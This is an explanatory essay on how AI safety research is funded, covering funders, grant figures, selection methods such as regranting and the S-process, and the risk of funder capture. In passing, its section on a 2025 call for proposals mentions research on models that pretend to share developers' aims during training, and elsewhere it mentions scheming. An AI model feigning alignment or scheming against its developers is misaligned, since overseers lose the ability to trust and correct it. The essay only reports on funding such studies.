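# How AI safety research funding is allocated, and the risk of funder capture

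## Who pays for AI safety research and who receives the money

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by behaving in ways nobody intended. Some researchers look inside a model to work out how it arrives at an answer. Others test models, for instance to see whether one could help an amateur make a pathogen. Funding goes mostly to salaries and computing time, and it comes from AI companies, philanthropists, governments and, since 2025, foundations whose wealth is stock in an AI company.

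Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own safety teams and also support outsiders. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, companies back an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto, Morgan State University and the biosecurity group SecureBio among the grantees chosen from over 100 proposals. Companies also give support other than cash. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly.

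The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It makes grants and advises wealthy people on theirs. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $4 billion across all causes, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and in 2026 also from Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other donors. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academics.

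Governments run institutes and fund universities. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies advanced models and gives grants. Its Alignment Project, a pooled fund with contributions from companies and foundations, totals more than £27 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

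The newest funders hold stock in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic promises 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders agree.

Safety teams at AI companies draw on their employer's budget. University groups usually apply for grants for specific projects. Coefficient, for example, funded Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that evaluators now run on models before release. Independent non-profits tend to rely on several grants at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a Georgetown University centre and the companies' own AI Safety Fund among the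 research group's backers.

Public institutes can both provide and receive research funding. A central body is a national or international institution that does research, distributes grants, or does both, as the UK institute does. A regional body funds or does research for a country or region outside the field's main centres. One example is the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Its funders include the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors.

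### What the figures count

Funders announce money at different stages, and they use the word "commit" for most of them. A pledge is a promise of future giving, made before the donor has decided who gets what. Committed money is money that a funder has formally approved for a recipient or a shared fund, and paid money has left the funder's account. The amounts at each stage can differ widely. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements for all purposes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund relays. Even a named recipient may not receive the money. SFF withdrew one recommendation in October 2026, three days after announcing it, because of public statements by the researcher concerned.

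Scope causes as much confusion as timing. For Coefficient alone there are three defensible figures for 2025:

- Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024.
- Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post of September 2026, gives $351 million, up from $168 million, because it adds security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations).
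- Manifund reaches $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of them for a fund covering global catastrophic risks in general.

Large grants also run over several years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the grant that supports Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, at $36 million, whereas Coefficient Giving gives a figure of more than $70 million over two years. Stan's figure is about half of that, so it may cover only one year.

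| Source of money | Amount and year | Status | Who receives it, and what the figure covers | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own budgets | No reliable figure | Unknown | In-house safety teams | None |
| Good Ventures and other donors, through Coefficient | $351m, 2025 | Committed | Non-profits, university groups and people entering the field | Coefficient Giving |
| The same | Over $1bn, 2026 | Part committed, part forecast | As above; August alone brought $352m | Coefficient Giving |
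| Donors whom Longview advises | Over $60m, 2025 | Committed and paid, not separated | Organisations that Longview recommends | Manifund |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz, through SFF | $63m, 2026 main round | Pledged, as recommendations | 114 organisations, not all of them in AI | Manifund |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | Up to $100m, 2026 | Pledged | All its fields, animal welfare included | Manifund |
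| Astralis Foundation | Over $60m, 2026 to August | Pledged and committed, not separated | Groups in Europe and Asia, regional bodies among them | Manifund |
| Jan Beckers, a German investor | €50m over 3 to 7 years, from 2026 | Pledged | Individuals and young organisations | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m, 2025 | Committed | 27 research projects | Manifund |
| Alignment Project (government, companies, foundations) | Over £27m, 2026 | Committed | Outside projects, typically £50,000 to £1m each | BusinessToday |
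| AI companies, through the AI Safety Fund | Over $10m, since 2023 | Mostly paid | Universities and independent groups | Manifund |
| Nvidia | Computing power valued at $250m over 5 years, from 2026 | Pledged, in kind | UK research on AI agents | Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $41m, 2025 | Paid | Grants for every purpose | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI Foundation, "AI resilience" | Over $130m, 2026 | Pledged | No list of recipients by 1 November 2026 | Manifund |
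| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares, 2026 | Pledged | No stated amount for safety research | Anthropic |

"AI resilience", one of three programmes the OpenAI Foundation lists, includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people, so only an unknown part of that row is safety research. The SFF row also includes other work, though probably a smaller share, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned 86% of the previous year's roughly $34 million to AI.

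AI companies' own spending on safety, the row without a number, could be among the largest. Coefficient Giving complains of losing recruits to safety jobs at big AI companies, which can pay millions of dollars a year. If a company employed 100 such people at $1 million each, their salaries alone would come to $100 million, nearly two thirds of what Coefficient gave to technical safety in 2025, and computing time would add to that. These figures are only illustrative, because no reliable total exists for any year.

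Disclosure would only partly help in totalling what companies spend on safety. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research has both public benefit and for-profit value, and gives this as the reason for keeping it inside the company. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public and makes the product easier to sell, so its costs could be recorded as safety or product development. Government spending is hard to total for a similar reason. A public institute may test models, do research and award grants from one budget, and a research council may fund work on reliable software without calling it AI safety.

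Philanthropic funding is better documented, but summing the available figures doesn't give a reliable total. The entries for the 13 funders in Manifund's table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some dollars are counted twice because one funder often gives money to another, which then grants it out.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropic funding to limit climate change in 2023, about $9 billion to $15 billion, was some 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. That total is high compared with the $168 million Coefficient itself committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, so it presumably also includes a good deal of policy work.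 Coefficient was also recruiting donors at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the gap. If climate giving has stayed the same and the 2026 forecasts hold, the ratio is now between five and eight to one, though neither ratio shows how much funding AI safety should receive.

### The path of a grant

If a software engineer wants to move into safety research full-time, the money may originally come from Good Ventures. Good Ventures decides what falls within its scope, and it sometimes passes over opportunities that its adviser, Coefficient Giving, considers outstanding. Coefficient Giving mentions conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example.

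At Coefficient, one staff member investigates a proposed grant, and usually one other person has to approve it. Until September 2026, Coefficient ran its own programme of career grants for people like the engineer. It then handed the programme to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient now decides whether and how much to fund BlueDot, and BlueDot decides whether to fund the engineer. BlueDot's career grants go up to $200,000. The application takes about 45 minutes, and applicants wait an average of 12 days for an answer, according to Manifund. An engineer who receives a grant then decides how to do the work described in the application.

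Some grants pass through a fiscal host, which can legally receive charitable money, keeps the accounts and pays the researcher. This helps researchers who have no registered organisation of their own. A university does much the same for its staff. The organisation that holds the money does not necessarily choose the project. BusinessToday reported that when OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, Renaissance Philanthropy administered the grant, while the UK institute's existing process determined which projects received funding. Intermediaries also add costs. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which part-time evaluators advise several donors, adds a 5% fee to the grants it handles.

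Good Ventures chose its adviser, and the adviser chose BlueDot. Each choice limited the next, so a donor can shape a project without reading any applications.

### Influence, bias and capture

People who worry about this kind of reach often conflate several concerns. The mildest is a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias a judgement even if it hasn't. Tuna and Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic while funding research on the risks of such companies' products. In early 2025 they moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India.

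A funding effect is a measured difference in results or conclusions between studies with different kinds of sponsor. Suppose gum makers paid for half of fifty studies on whether chewing gum improves concentration. If their half reports a benefit twice as often as the other half, there is a funding effect. The effect is visible only when the studies are compared as a group, and it can occur even if no single study is dishonest. Its cause can't be determined from the difference alone.

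An agenda effect changes which questions people study, rather than the answers they reach. For example, a railway company might pay the local history society to write books about the town, provided that they are about trains. Every date in the books may be right, but nobody studies other parts of the town's history, such as its mill.

Funder capture occurs when researchers' dependence on a funder skews what they study, find or publish towards the funder's interests or beliefs. This can happen without any threat from the funder. Similarly, the editor of a small newspaper that depends on one car dealer's advertisements may stop following up complaints about the dealer's cars because losing the account would close the paper.

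Every grant programme sets priorities because none can pay for everything, so a funder's influence is not by itself capture. AI Forge asks for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Tallinn's published priorities include off-switches and speed limits for AI development. Both steer researchers, but they do so openly, so applicants with other ideas can see the terms and look elsewhere. The resulting agenda effect is usually intended.

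A funder's influence over a research group depends on how much the group needs its money. Two important questions are whether the group could publish a result that its main funder disliked and still pay salaries the following year, and whether anyone else would pay for research that the funder passes over. Coefficient Giving says that many of its leading grantees want no single source to supply more than a minority of their funds, and its chief executive warns in a letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 round, so a group with grants from both SFF and Coefficient may depend on his money more than its list of funders suggests.

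Capture is even harder to detect when funders and researchers share the same beliefs. Funders look for researchers who share their view of which risks matter, and researchers apply to funders who share theirs. A group that has always feared runaway AI does not change its views when it takes money from a donor with the same fear. But outsiders cannot distinguish it from a group that adopted the fear to get the grant without knowing what each would have studied with other funding.

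## How grant-makers choose projects

How funders select projects affects how easily researchers who don't share the funders' beliefs can get money. Some methods require several people to approve a project, while others let one enthusiastic person with a budget fund it. At least one medical research council chooses by lottery among the applications its reviewers consider good enough.

### A public call judged by staff

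Some grant-makers start with a request for proposals, a public call that names topics and invites grant applications. The Alignment Project does this, as did Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) in early 2025, when it wanted to fund more technical safety research. According to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from using commercial models to founding a research institute.

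Staff listed 21 research areas and marked the eight they most wanted to fund, including experiments on whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue others later. They also marked three areas where they would set a high bar for funding: building more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. They advised applicants choosing between areas to avoid these three.

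Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to answer within two weeks and asked the stronger applicants for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Those documents and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, but staff wanted to talk through their main doubts about a larger one. They aimed to decide within about two months of the application, and paid only after legal checks.

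Much of the selection happens before anyone applies, when staff write the list of topics. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with Coefficient Giving's grant-makers in which the trainee reads the literature, consults outside experts and drafts a section of a future call for proposals. The trainee also approaches researchers directly to interest them in neglected work, so the foundation doesn't depend entirely on who answers its calls.

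Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and said it wasn't a ranking of what mattered most. The list therefore influences the research agenda even if staff judge every application fairly. Someone with a new theory of alignment had to clear a higher bar than someone with an equally good experiment on deception, and could see this before applying.

The call closed on 15 April 2025. Coefficient's total for technical safety that year also includes funding outside this call, and readers can't tell from it how many applicants succeeded or whether their research was good.

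A funder can also scale back its plans after applicants have submitted their proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in early February 2026. Less than three weeks later, the foundation announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It kept evaluating the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than it had originally announced.

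### A programme director with a plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, appoints programme directors and gives each wide discretion over a budget. The director chooses a technical aim and assembles teams to pursue it. Researchers still submit proposals, but even a good one has to fit the director's plan.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Researchers would write a formal description of a system's surroundings, called a world model, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. They would then look for a computer-checkable proof that the system stays within those limits. ARIA assigned one set of teams to design a language for the world models, safety statements and proofs. The intended result was a single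 definition about as long as a dissertation.

At least six of the theory projects mention categories or category theory in their titles. Category theory is a very abstract way of describing how structures relate to each other. The teams come from universities as far apart as Edinburgh and Pisa, and two of the project leads are independent researchers. A typical review panel would probably not fund so many projects based on one branch of mathematics. If this mathematics turns out to be the wrong foundation, many of the projects will suffer together.

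The programme has since changed direction. The theory teams' original brief was about checking AI systems, but ARIA now says it aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems", which would include software and the machinery it controls. At its launch in 2024 the programme had a separate area for machine learning, whereas its current areas are tooling and applications. ARIA also accepts applications for cybersecurity work on a rolling basis.

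That is a big change for a research programme to make in about two years. It may well be the right one, since AI agents have become much better at writing and checking code in that time, and a director can react to such news faster than a committee tied to a five-year plan. But the change can also hurt researchers, because a team that hired people to work on one aim may find that its funder has moved on to another. ARIA lists at least seven of the theory projects as closed and eleven as active. A closed project may have finished on schedule or ended early, so it is unclear from these labels how much of the turnover came from the change of direction.

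### Regranting

Regranting lets more people choose projects, each with a much smaller budget. A donor gives money to a programme, which gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to award as grants on their own judgement. Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million for its 2025 programme when it announced its first ten regrantors. They included researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Each had at least $100,000, meant mainly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early-stage projects.

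A researcher can post a project on Manifund's site and hope a regrantor notices it, but regrantors also look for projects themselves. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked Forethought, a group that studies how society could handle superintelligent AI, to apply. He then gave it $200,000, and four other regrantors brought the total to $365,000.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth about $2 million in total, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Regrantors paid for conference travel, software for testing models, and an AI safety musical. Gavin Leech put $97,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. The average grant was about $14,000, but eight projects received more than half the money, so the portfolio is less varied than the number of grants might suggest.

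The main argument for regranting is that it is fast. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, gives the example of Timaeus, a research group whose first funders were Manifund's regrantors, although others later gave it more. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), also a Manifund publication, adds that foundations need time to hire and train professional grant-makers, whereas it is easy to give a bigger budget to a regrantor who has chosen well. Manifund has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is plausible, at least for small grants, where a long investigation could cost more than a mistake.

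Regrantors mostly find projects through people they know. Joel Becker of METR gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Donors choose experts as regrantors partly for such contacts, but regrantors can easily miss a good researcher whom neither they nor their contacts have met.

Regrantors' ties to applicants also create conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue, while her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. She disclosed this alongside the grant. Manifund publishes each grant's regrantor, recipient and amount, along with the regrantor's reasons, and directs grants that can't be public to other funders. Marius Hobbhahn disclosed that he had spent about half of his remaining budget on Lightcone, although he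 had meant to fund individuals who study whether AI systems scheme against their developers. A donor who had given him money for that research might have been disappointed, but could have learned about the grant from Manifund.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also relies on individual enthusiasm, but combines it with group discussion and an algorithm. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", divides the money according to how much good evaluators think each additional dollar would do.

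At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an application goes first to "speculators", trusted people who can make quick grants from their own budgets. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one of these speculation grants, so in practice an applicant needs one to be evaluated. Most organisations get the money within a month of approval. If the main evaluators later think well of the grant, SFF refills the speculator's budget. This rewards speculators for choosing well, but also for guessing what the evaluators will like.

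The main evaluators, called recommenders, then estimate how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant. For example, a recommender might judge that a group badly needs its first $100,000 but would do little with more. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them. Meanwhile, the funder makes similar estimates for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them can allocate. The recommenders then take turns in the algorithm (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). At each turn, the next portion of a recommender's money goes to the applicant that the recommender values funding most, given what the applicant has already received from everyone.

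In an invented example, a donor gives two recommenders, Ana and Ben, $200,000 each to allocate among three applicant groups in steps of $100,000. Ana and Ben score how much good a first, second and third $100,000 would do for each group, regardless of who provides it.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project | 9, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.5, 3.5, 1 |
| Testing lab | 7, 5, 3 | 9, 7, 5 | 8, 6, 4 |
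| Training course | 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the theory project, which she scores at 9. Ben then gives $100,000 to the testing lab, which he also scores at 9. On her next turn, Ana scores a second $100,000 for the theory project at 7, a first $100,000 for the training course at 6, and a second $100,000 for the lab at 5, so she picks the theory project again. She had scored the lab's first $100,000 at 7, but Ben has already given it. Ben scores a second $100,000 for the lab at 7 and a first $100,000 for the course at 8, so he gives his last $100,000 to the course. The theory project ends up with $200,000, and the lab and the course with $100,000 each.

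A committee that averaged the scores would have spent the same $400,000 differently. The four highest averages are 8, 7, 6 and 5, all for the lab and the course, which would get $200,000 each. The theory project's first step averages 4.5, so it would get nothing. Under the S-process, Ben can try to persuade Ana to change her mind, but if he fails, he can only withhold his own share from the project. The donor, however, could have stopped the project by giving Ana nothing to allocate.

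SFF also includes a simulated recommender whose values are the average of everyone's. If the donor in the example gave this recommender another $100,000, the money would go to the testing lab, where the average value of a second step is 6.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money in steps of $1,000 among many applicants. In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in a Main Track and two smaller tracks, one told to give extra weight to freedom and the other to fairness. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of AI catastrophe for decades. The Freedom Track's three recommenders allocated $1,561,000 of this, and the typical recommender allocated nothing. MIRI could collect most of the money only by raising matching donations elsewhere.

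This looks like the theory project in the example, though a zero from the average recommender is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. The average recommender allocated only about a tenth of the round's $34 million, and it gives nothing to a group whose needs others have already met. Ovelle Bio is a clearer case of disagreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $667,000 for the company, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice. SFF says it prefers projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

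The weight a funder gives each recommender can greatly change the outcome. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its Freedom Track to allocate $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but the track allocated about $14 million. The fund expected the same range for its Fairness Track, which allocated $1.8 million. Jaan Tallinn, the round's only funder, decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. An applicant therefore needed support from a recommender whom Tallinn trusted with enough money to fund the project.

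Recommenders are also short of time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2024, compares the work to blitz chess in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024). He had well over 100 applications to assess, with three or four meetings of about three hours each. He read most applications once, and even the promising ones rarely got more than a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes and a little reading. He felt surest when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouched for it, and he admitted that this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it, and apologised to good projects that he might have backed if he'd had time to investigate them. SFF now requires recommenders only to skim every application that has a speculation grant.

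Applicants also adapt to the method. After his first round in 2021, Zvi wrote that the process rewarded people who asked for large sums. In 2024 he found many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent, so he deliberately rated modest requests more highly. A change in how recommenders enter their values made this easier, since they could now give a high value to the first $100,000 of a grant and almost none to the rest.

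A full round of the S-process takes six to eight months. Oliver Habryka, who helped build it, says he is proud of it, but in Chen and Habryka's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he also says he wants a system that needs less trust and doesn't require donors to build their own foundations.

### Reviewer agreement and the case for a lottery

All these methods assume that somebody can tell a better proposal from a worse one. The best-known test of that assumption comes from medicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process and had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 real applications, with several reviewers for each. Two reviewers' scores were no closer for the same application than for different ones, and the result depended more on the reviewer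 than on the application's content.

Peer review may still be useful. All 25 applications eventually won NIH funding, some after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. They might disagree about those and still recognise a weak one. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva et al., 2021) tested this explanation on data from actual grant reviews. Reviewers agreed well across the full range of applications, but agreement could drop to zero when the analysis included only the best ones.

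Together the two studies suggest that reviewers can remove weak proposals but struggle to rank strong ones. The first finding probably applies to AI safety, where funders get applications from beginners as well as established laboratories. The second may apply too, perhaps with even less agreement among reviewers. The cancer researchers on Pier's panels work in a field that broadly agrees on what a sound experiment looks like, while AI safety researchers disagree about whether whole lines of work, such as abstract theory, will help at all. But foundation staff can phone an applicant about a doubtful point, which the reviewers in Pier's experiment could not do. Given these differences, the medical figures are unlikely to apply exactly.

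If reviewers can't reliably rank the strong proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers decide only whether each application meets a quality bar, and the funder draws at random from those that do. If 30 applications pass and there is money for 10, each has a one-in-three chance. Ranking the 30 by unreliable scores and funding the top 10 is also close to a lottery, but it takes longer and leaves more room for favouritism.

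The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports a survey of the scheme's applicants, which received 126 replies. For these grants, 63% favoured the lottery and 25% opposed it, while for other types of grant 40% were in favour and 37% opposed. Applicants who had won were more supportive. Most applicants said that the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which weakens the case that it saves researchers' time. The survey measured whether applicants accepted the lottery, so it can't show whether the winners did better research than a panel's choices would have.

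Lotteries fail when the quality bar for entry is set at the wrong level. If it's too low, the draw will fund weak projects, and if it's too high, the reviewers' preferences have already determined the result. A lottery can also fund several copies of the same experiment, and it can't direct extra money to a subject nobody has covered. In AI safety, a lottery would probably suit small grants for people entering the field, because funders see many similar applicants and have little evidence about any of them. It would be a poor way to choose which large laboratory to support for the next three years.

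### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Diversity of bets | Accountability | Exposure to one person's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public call | About two months for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Limited by the topic list | Topics are public; staff answer to the foundation | Moderate, since several staff share the work |
| Programme director | Varies; some funding is rolling | Narrow within one programme | A named person with a public list of projects | High |
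| Regranting | Fast, with no committee | Wide, though regrantors often back the same groups | Names, amounts and reasons are public | High for each grant, lower for the whole programme |
| S-process | Six to eight months, with some early money | Wide | Amounts are public by track; some recommenders are anonymous | One recommender can fund a project, and the funder weights the recommenders |
| Partial lottery | Depends on the screening | Wide among applications above the bar | Anyone can check the rules and the draw | Low once the bar is set |

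A mathematician with an unusual theory of alignment and no contacts in the field would face different obstacles under each funding method. In Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, she would have had to meet the high bar for new approaches. An ARIA director might fund her generously, but only if her theory suited the programme. Regranting and the S-process should help her because she would need only one champion, but busy champions rely on people they know. A lottery would give her the same chance as a well-connected applicant, provided the reviewers understood her theory well enough to let it into the draw.

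Shared decisions aren't always more accountable than individual ones. Manifund's regrantors act alone, yet a reader can find out who paid for the film and why. In SFF's 2025 round, three of the twelve recommenders were anonymous and the announcement gives amounts by track, so outsiders can't trace MIRI's money to a particular person. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI, though that track supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's total. SFF has recommenders declare such ties so that their colleagues can vote on whether to recuse them, but the published table doesn't show who, if anyone, was recused.

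Under any of these methods, a funder can still shape the outcome by choosing who decides. Even with a lottery, the funder appoints the reviewers who judge which applications are good enough to enter the draw.

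## Dividing a budget among companies, universities, independent groups and public institutes

A funder with a good way of choosing projects still has to decide how much money to set aside for each kind of recipient. Economists have a standard rule for this. The funder keeps moving money to wherever the next dollar would do more good, and stops when the last dollar does equal good everywhere. For four recipients, the rule is:

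V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = V₃′(x₃) = V₄′(x₄)

Here x₁ is the amount the first recipient gets, and V₁′(x₁) is the good that one more dollar would do there. A laboratory with an excellent record may still be the wrong place for more money if its best people already have all the funding they can use. A recipient should get nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar given elsewhere.

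The rule is hard to apply to AI safety research because nobody knows what the next dollar will achieve. A funder may wait years to learn whether a theory of alignment was right. If a disaster never happens, it will be very hard to tell which project, if any, prevented it.

Research projects also produce different kinds of knowledge. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research that collects data from people. One interviewee lost a major grant and could not run a study expected to cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, presumably excluding salaries. A funder that counted papers would have little reason to fund the $300,000 study, but 300 papers about models' test scores might not show how people behave when they use the models. Someone has to judge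 the value of each kind of knowledge before a formula can help divide the budget.

Grants also affect each other's value. A university grant might train a student whom an independent group hires two years later. If the funder expands the group first, the group may find nobody to hire, or it may hire away the people who would have taught the next students. The funder therefore can't work out the best amount for each recipient separately.

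### What each kind of recipient offers

Companies have by far the best access to advanced models and computing power. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the US government gave universities $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. These figures cover AI in general, so they are weak evidence of who does the most safety research, but they do show that companies own most of the systems that safety researchers want to study.

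Researchers at poorer universities often rely on free versions of commercial models, which a company can restrict or withdraw at any time. Publicly funded computers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol help with experiments on models that anyone can download, but they can't give a university access to a company's unreleased model. Public institutes are more likely to get that access. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, says the AI Security Institute has access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

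Companies can also outbid other employers. Coefficient Giving has complained about safety jobs that pay millions of dollars a year, and Chesterman and Loy say the movement of AI researchers from universities to industry is well documented. But some people leave companies for public institutes. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Interesting work and early access to models can evidently make up for some of the difference in pay.

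When a grant-funded university student joins a company's safety team, the field keeps a researcher, but the funder has paid to train an employee for a very rich company. That may still be a good use of a grant. Companies train their own recruits too, but it would be risky for the field to depend on them for all its new researchers.

A company can hold back its researchers' results if they might hurt sales. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that AI companies have a business incentive to make their models look robust. Professors are usually freer to publish, but their students may not feel free to choose a topic. One doctoral student described slipping questions they cared about into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research to their adviser.

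Universities also charge overhead for buildings and administration. *A new paradigm for the scientific enterprise* (2018) puts this at "often over 50%" of a grant, in which case $1 million would buy less than $500,000 of research. Foundations often negotiate lower rates. Some of the overhead pays for useful services, such as the ethics committees that review studies on people. Interviewees in Bo and colleagues' study said that companies and non-profits often lack such committees, and one non-profit dealt with this by funding fellowships for university students.

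The table gives typical cases, and there are exceptions to most of the entries.

| | Company team | University group | Independent group | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | Direct, including unreleased models | Mostly public versions | Mostly public versions, with some early access | Early access where companies agree |
| Computing power | Very large, though product teams compete for it | Small, plus shared public machines | Whatever grants and donated credits allow | Substantial in the UK, less elsewhere |
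| Pay | Highest | Usually lowest | Varies with funding | Usually below company pay |
| Freedom to publish | The employer can refuse | High for professors, lower for students | High, but funders and access agreements can matter | Secrecy and access agreements limit it |
| Training new researchers | Mostly for its own needs | Main source of people with doctorates | Short fellowships and mentoring | On-the-job training |
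| Time horizon | Often the next product release | Several years | Often the length of a grant | Depends on budgets and ministers |
| Overhead | Hard to separate from business costs | High | Usually lower, but the group pays for its own office and accounts | Part of general government costs |

### Paying for research inside companies

A foundation or government has good reasons to consider funding a company's safety team. Company researchers can study a model during training and persuade colleagues to change it before release, while an outsider may not find a fault until millions of people are using the model. The company also already has the computers, so a donor might need to pay only for staff.

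The main argument against funding safety research at companies is that a grant may replace money the company would have spent anyway. Suppose a foundation gives a company $2 million for safety research, and the company would otherwise have spent $1.5 million of its own on the same work. The grant adds $500,000 of research and frees $1.5 million for anything else, including making models more powerful. If a grant to a university group would replace nothing, the company's team would have to do four times as much good per dollar to match that group. The ratio could be lower, because another funder might have paid for the university's project, but the university is much less likely to have $1.5 million of its own available.

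How much a grant to a company replaces the company's own spending probably depends on the subject. According to research that Chesterman and Loy cite, companies concentrate on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and are less likely to support research on problems like bias in models already in use. Companies therefore have their own reasons to pay for pre-release work, and Anthropic has said that its safety research has commercial value. A donor is more likely to add something by paying for work that the company neglects.

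There seems to be no published estimate of how much AI companies reduce their own safety spending when they receive outside money. To make one, a researcher would need to know what a company would have budgeted without the grant. A donor could ask for evidence that the company had already turned a project down, but managers might then reject good projects, hoping a donor would pay for them.

A government can end up subsidising companies without giving them cash. When a public institute tests a new model, taxpayers may be paying for checks that the developer should have done. Governments still have a good reason to run these tests, because they need a judgement from someone who isn't selling the model, and a grant to the company's own team can't provide that. Grants to company teams are therefore best kept for work that only insiders can do and that the company has a clear record of not funding.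 For most other questions, a donor can pay an independent group that has negotiated access to the model.

### A central body's own research or outside grants

A central body such as the UK institute has to divide its money between its own researchers and outsiders. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its US counterpart's at $10 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the UK government's 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for the institute. That would last between three and four years at £66 million a year.

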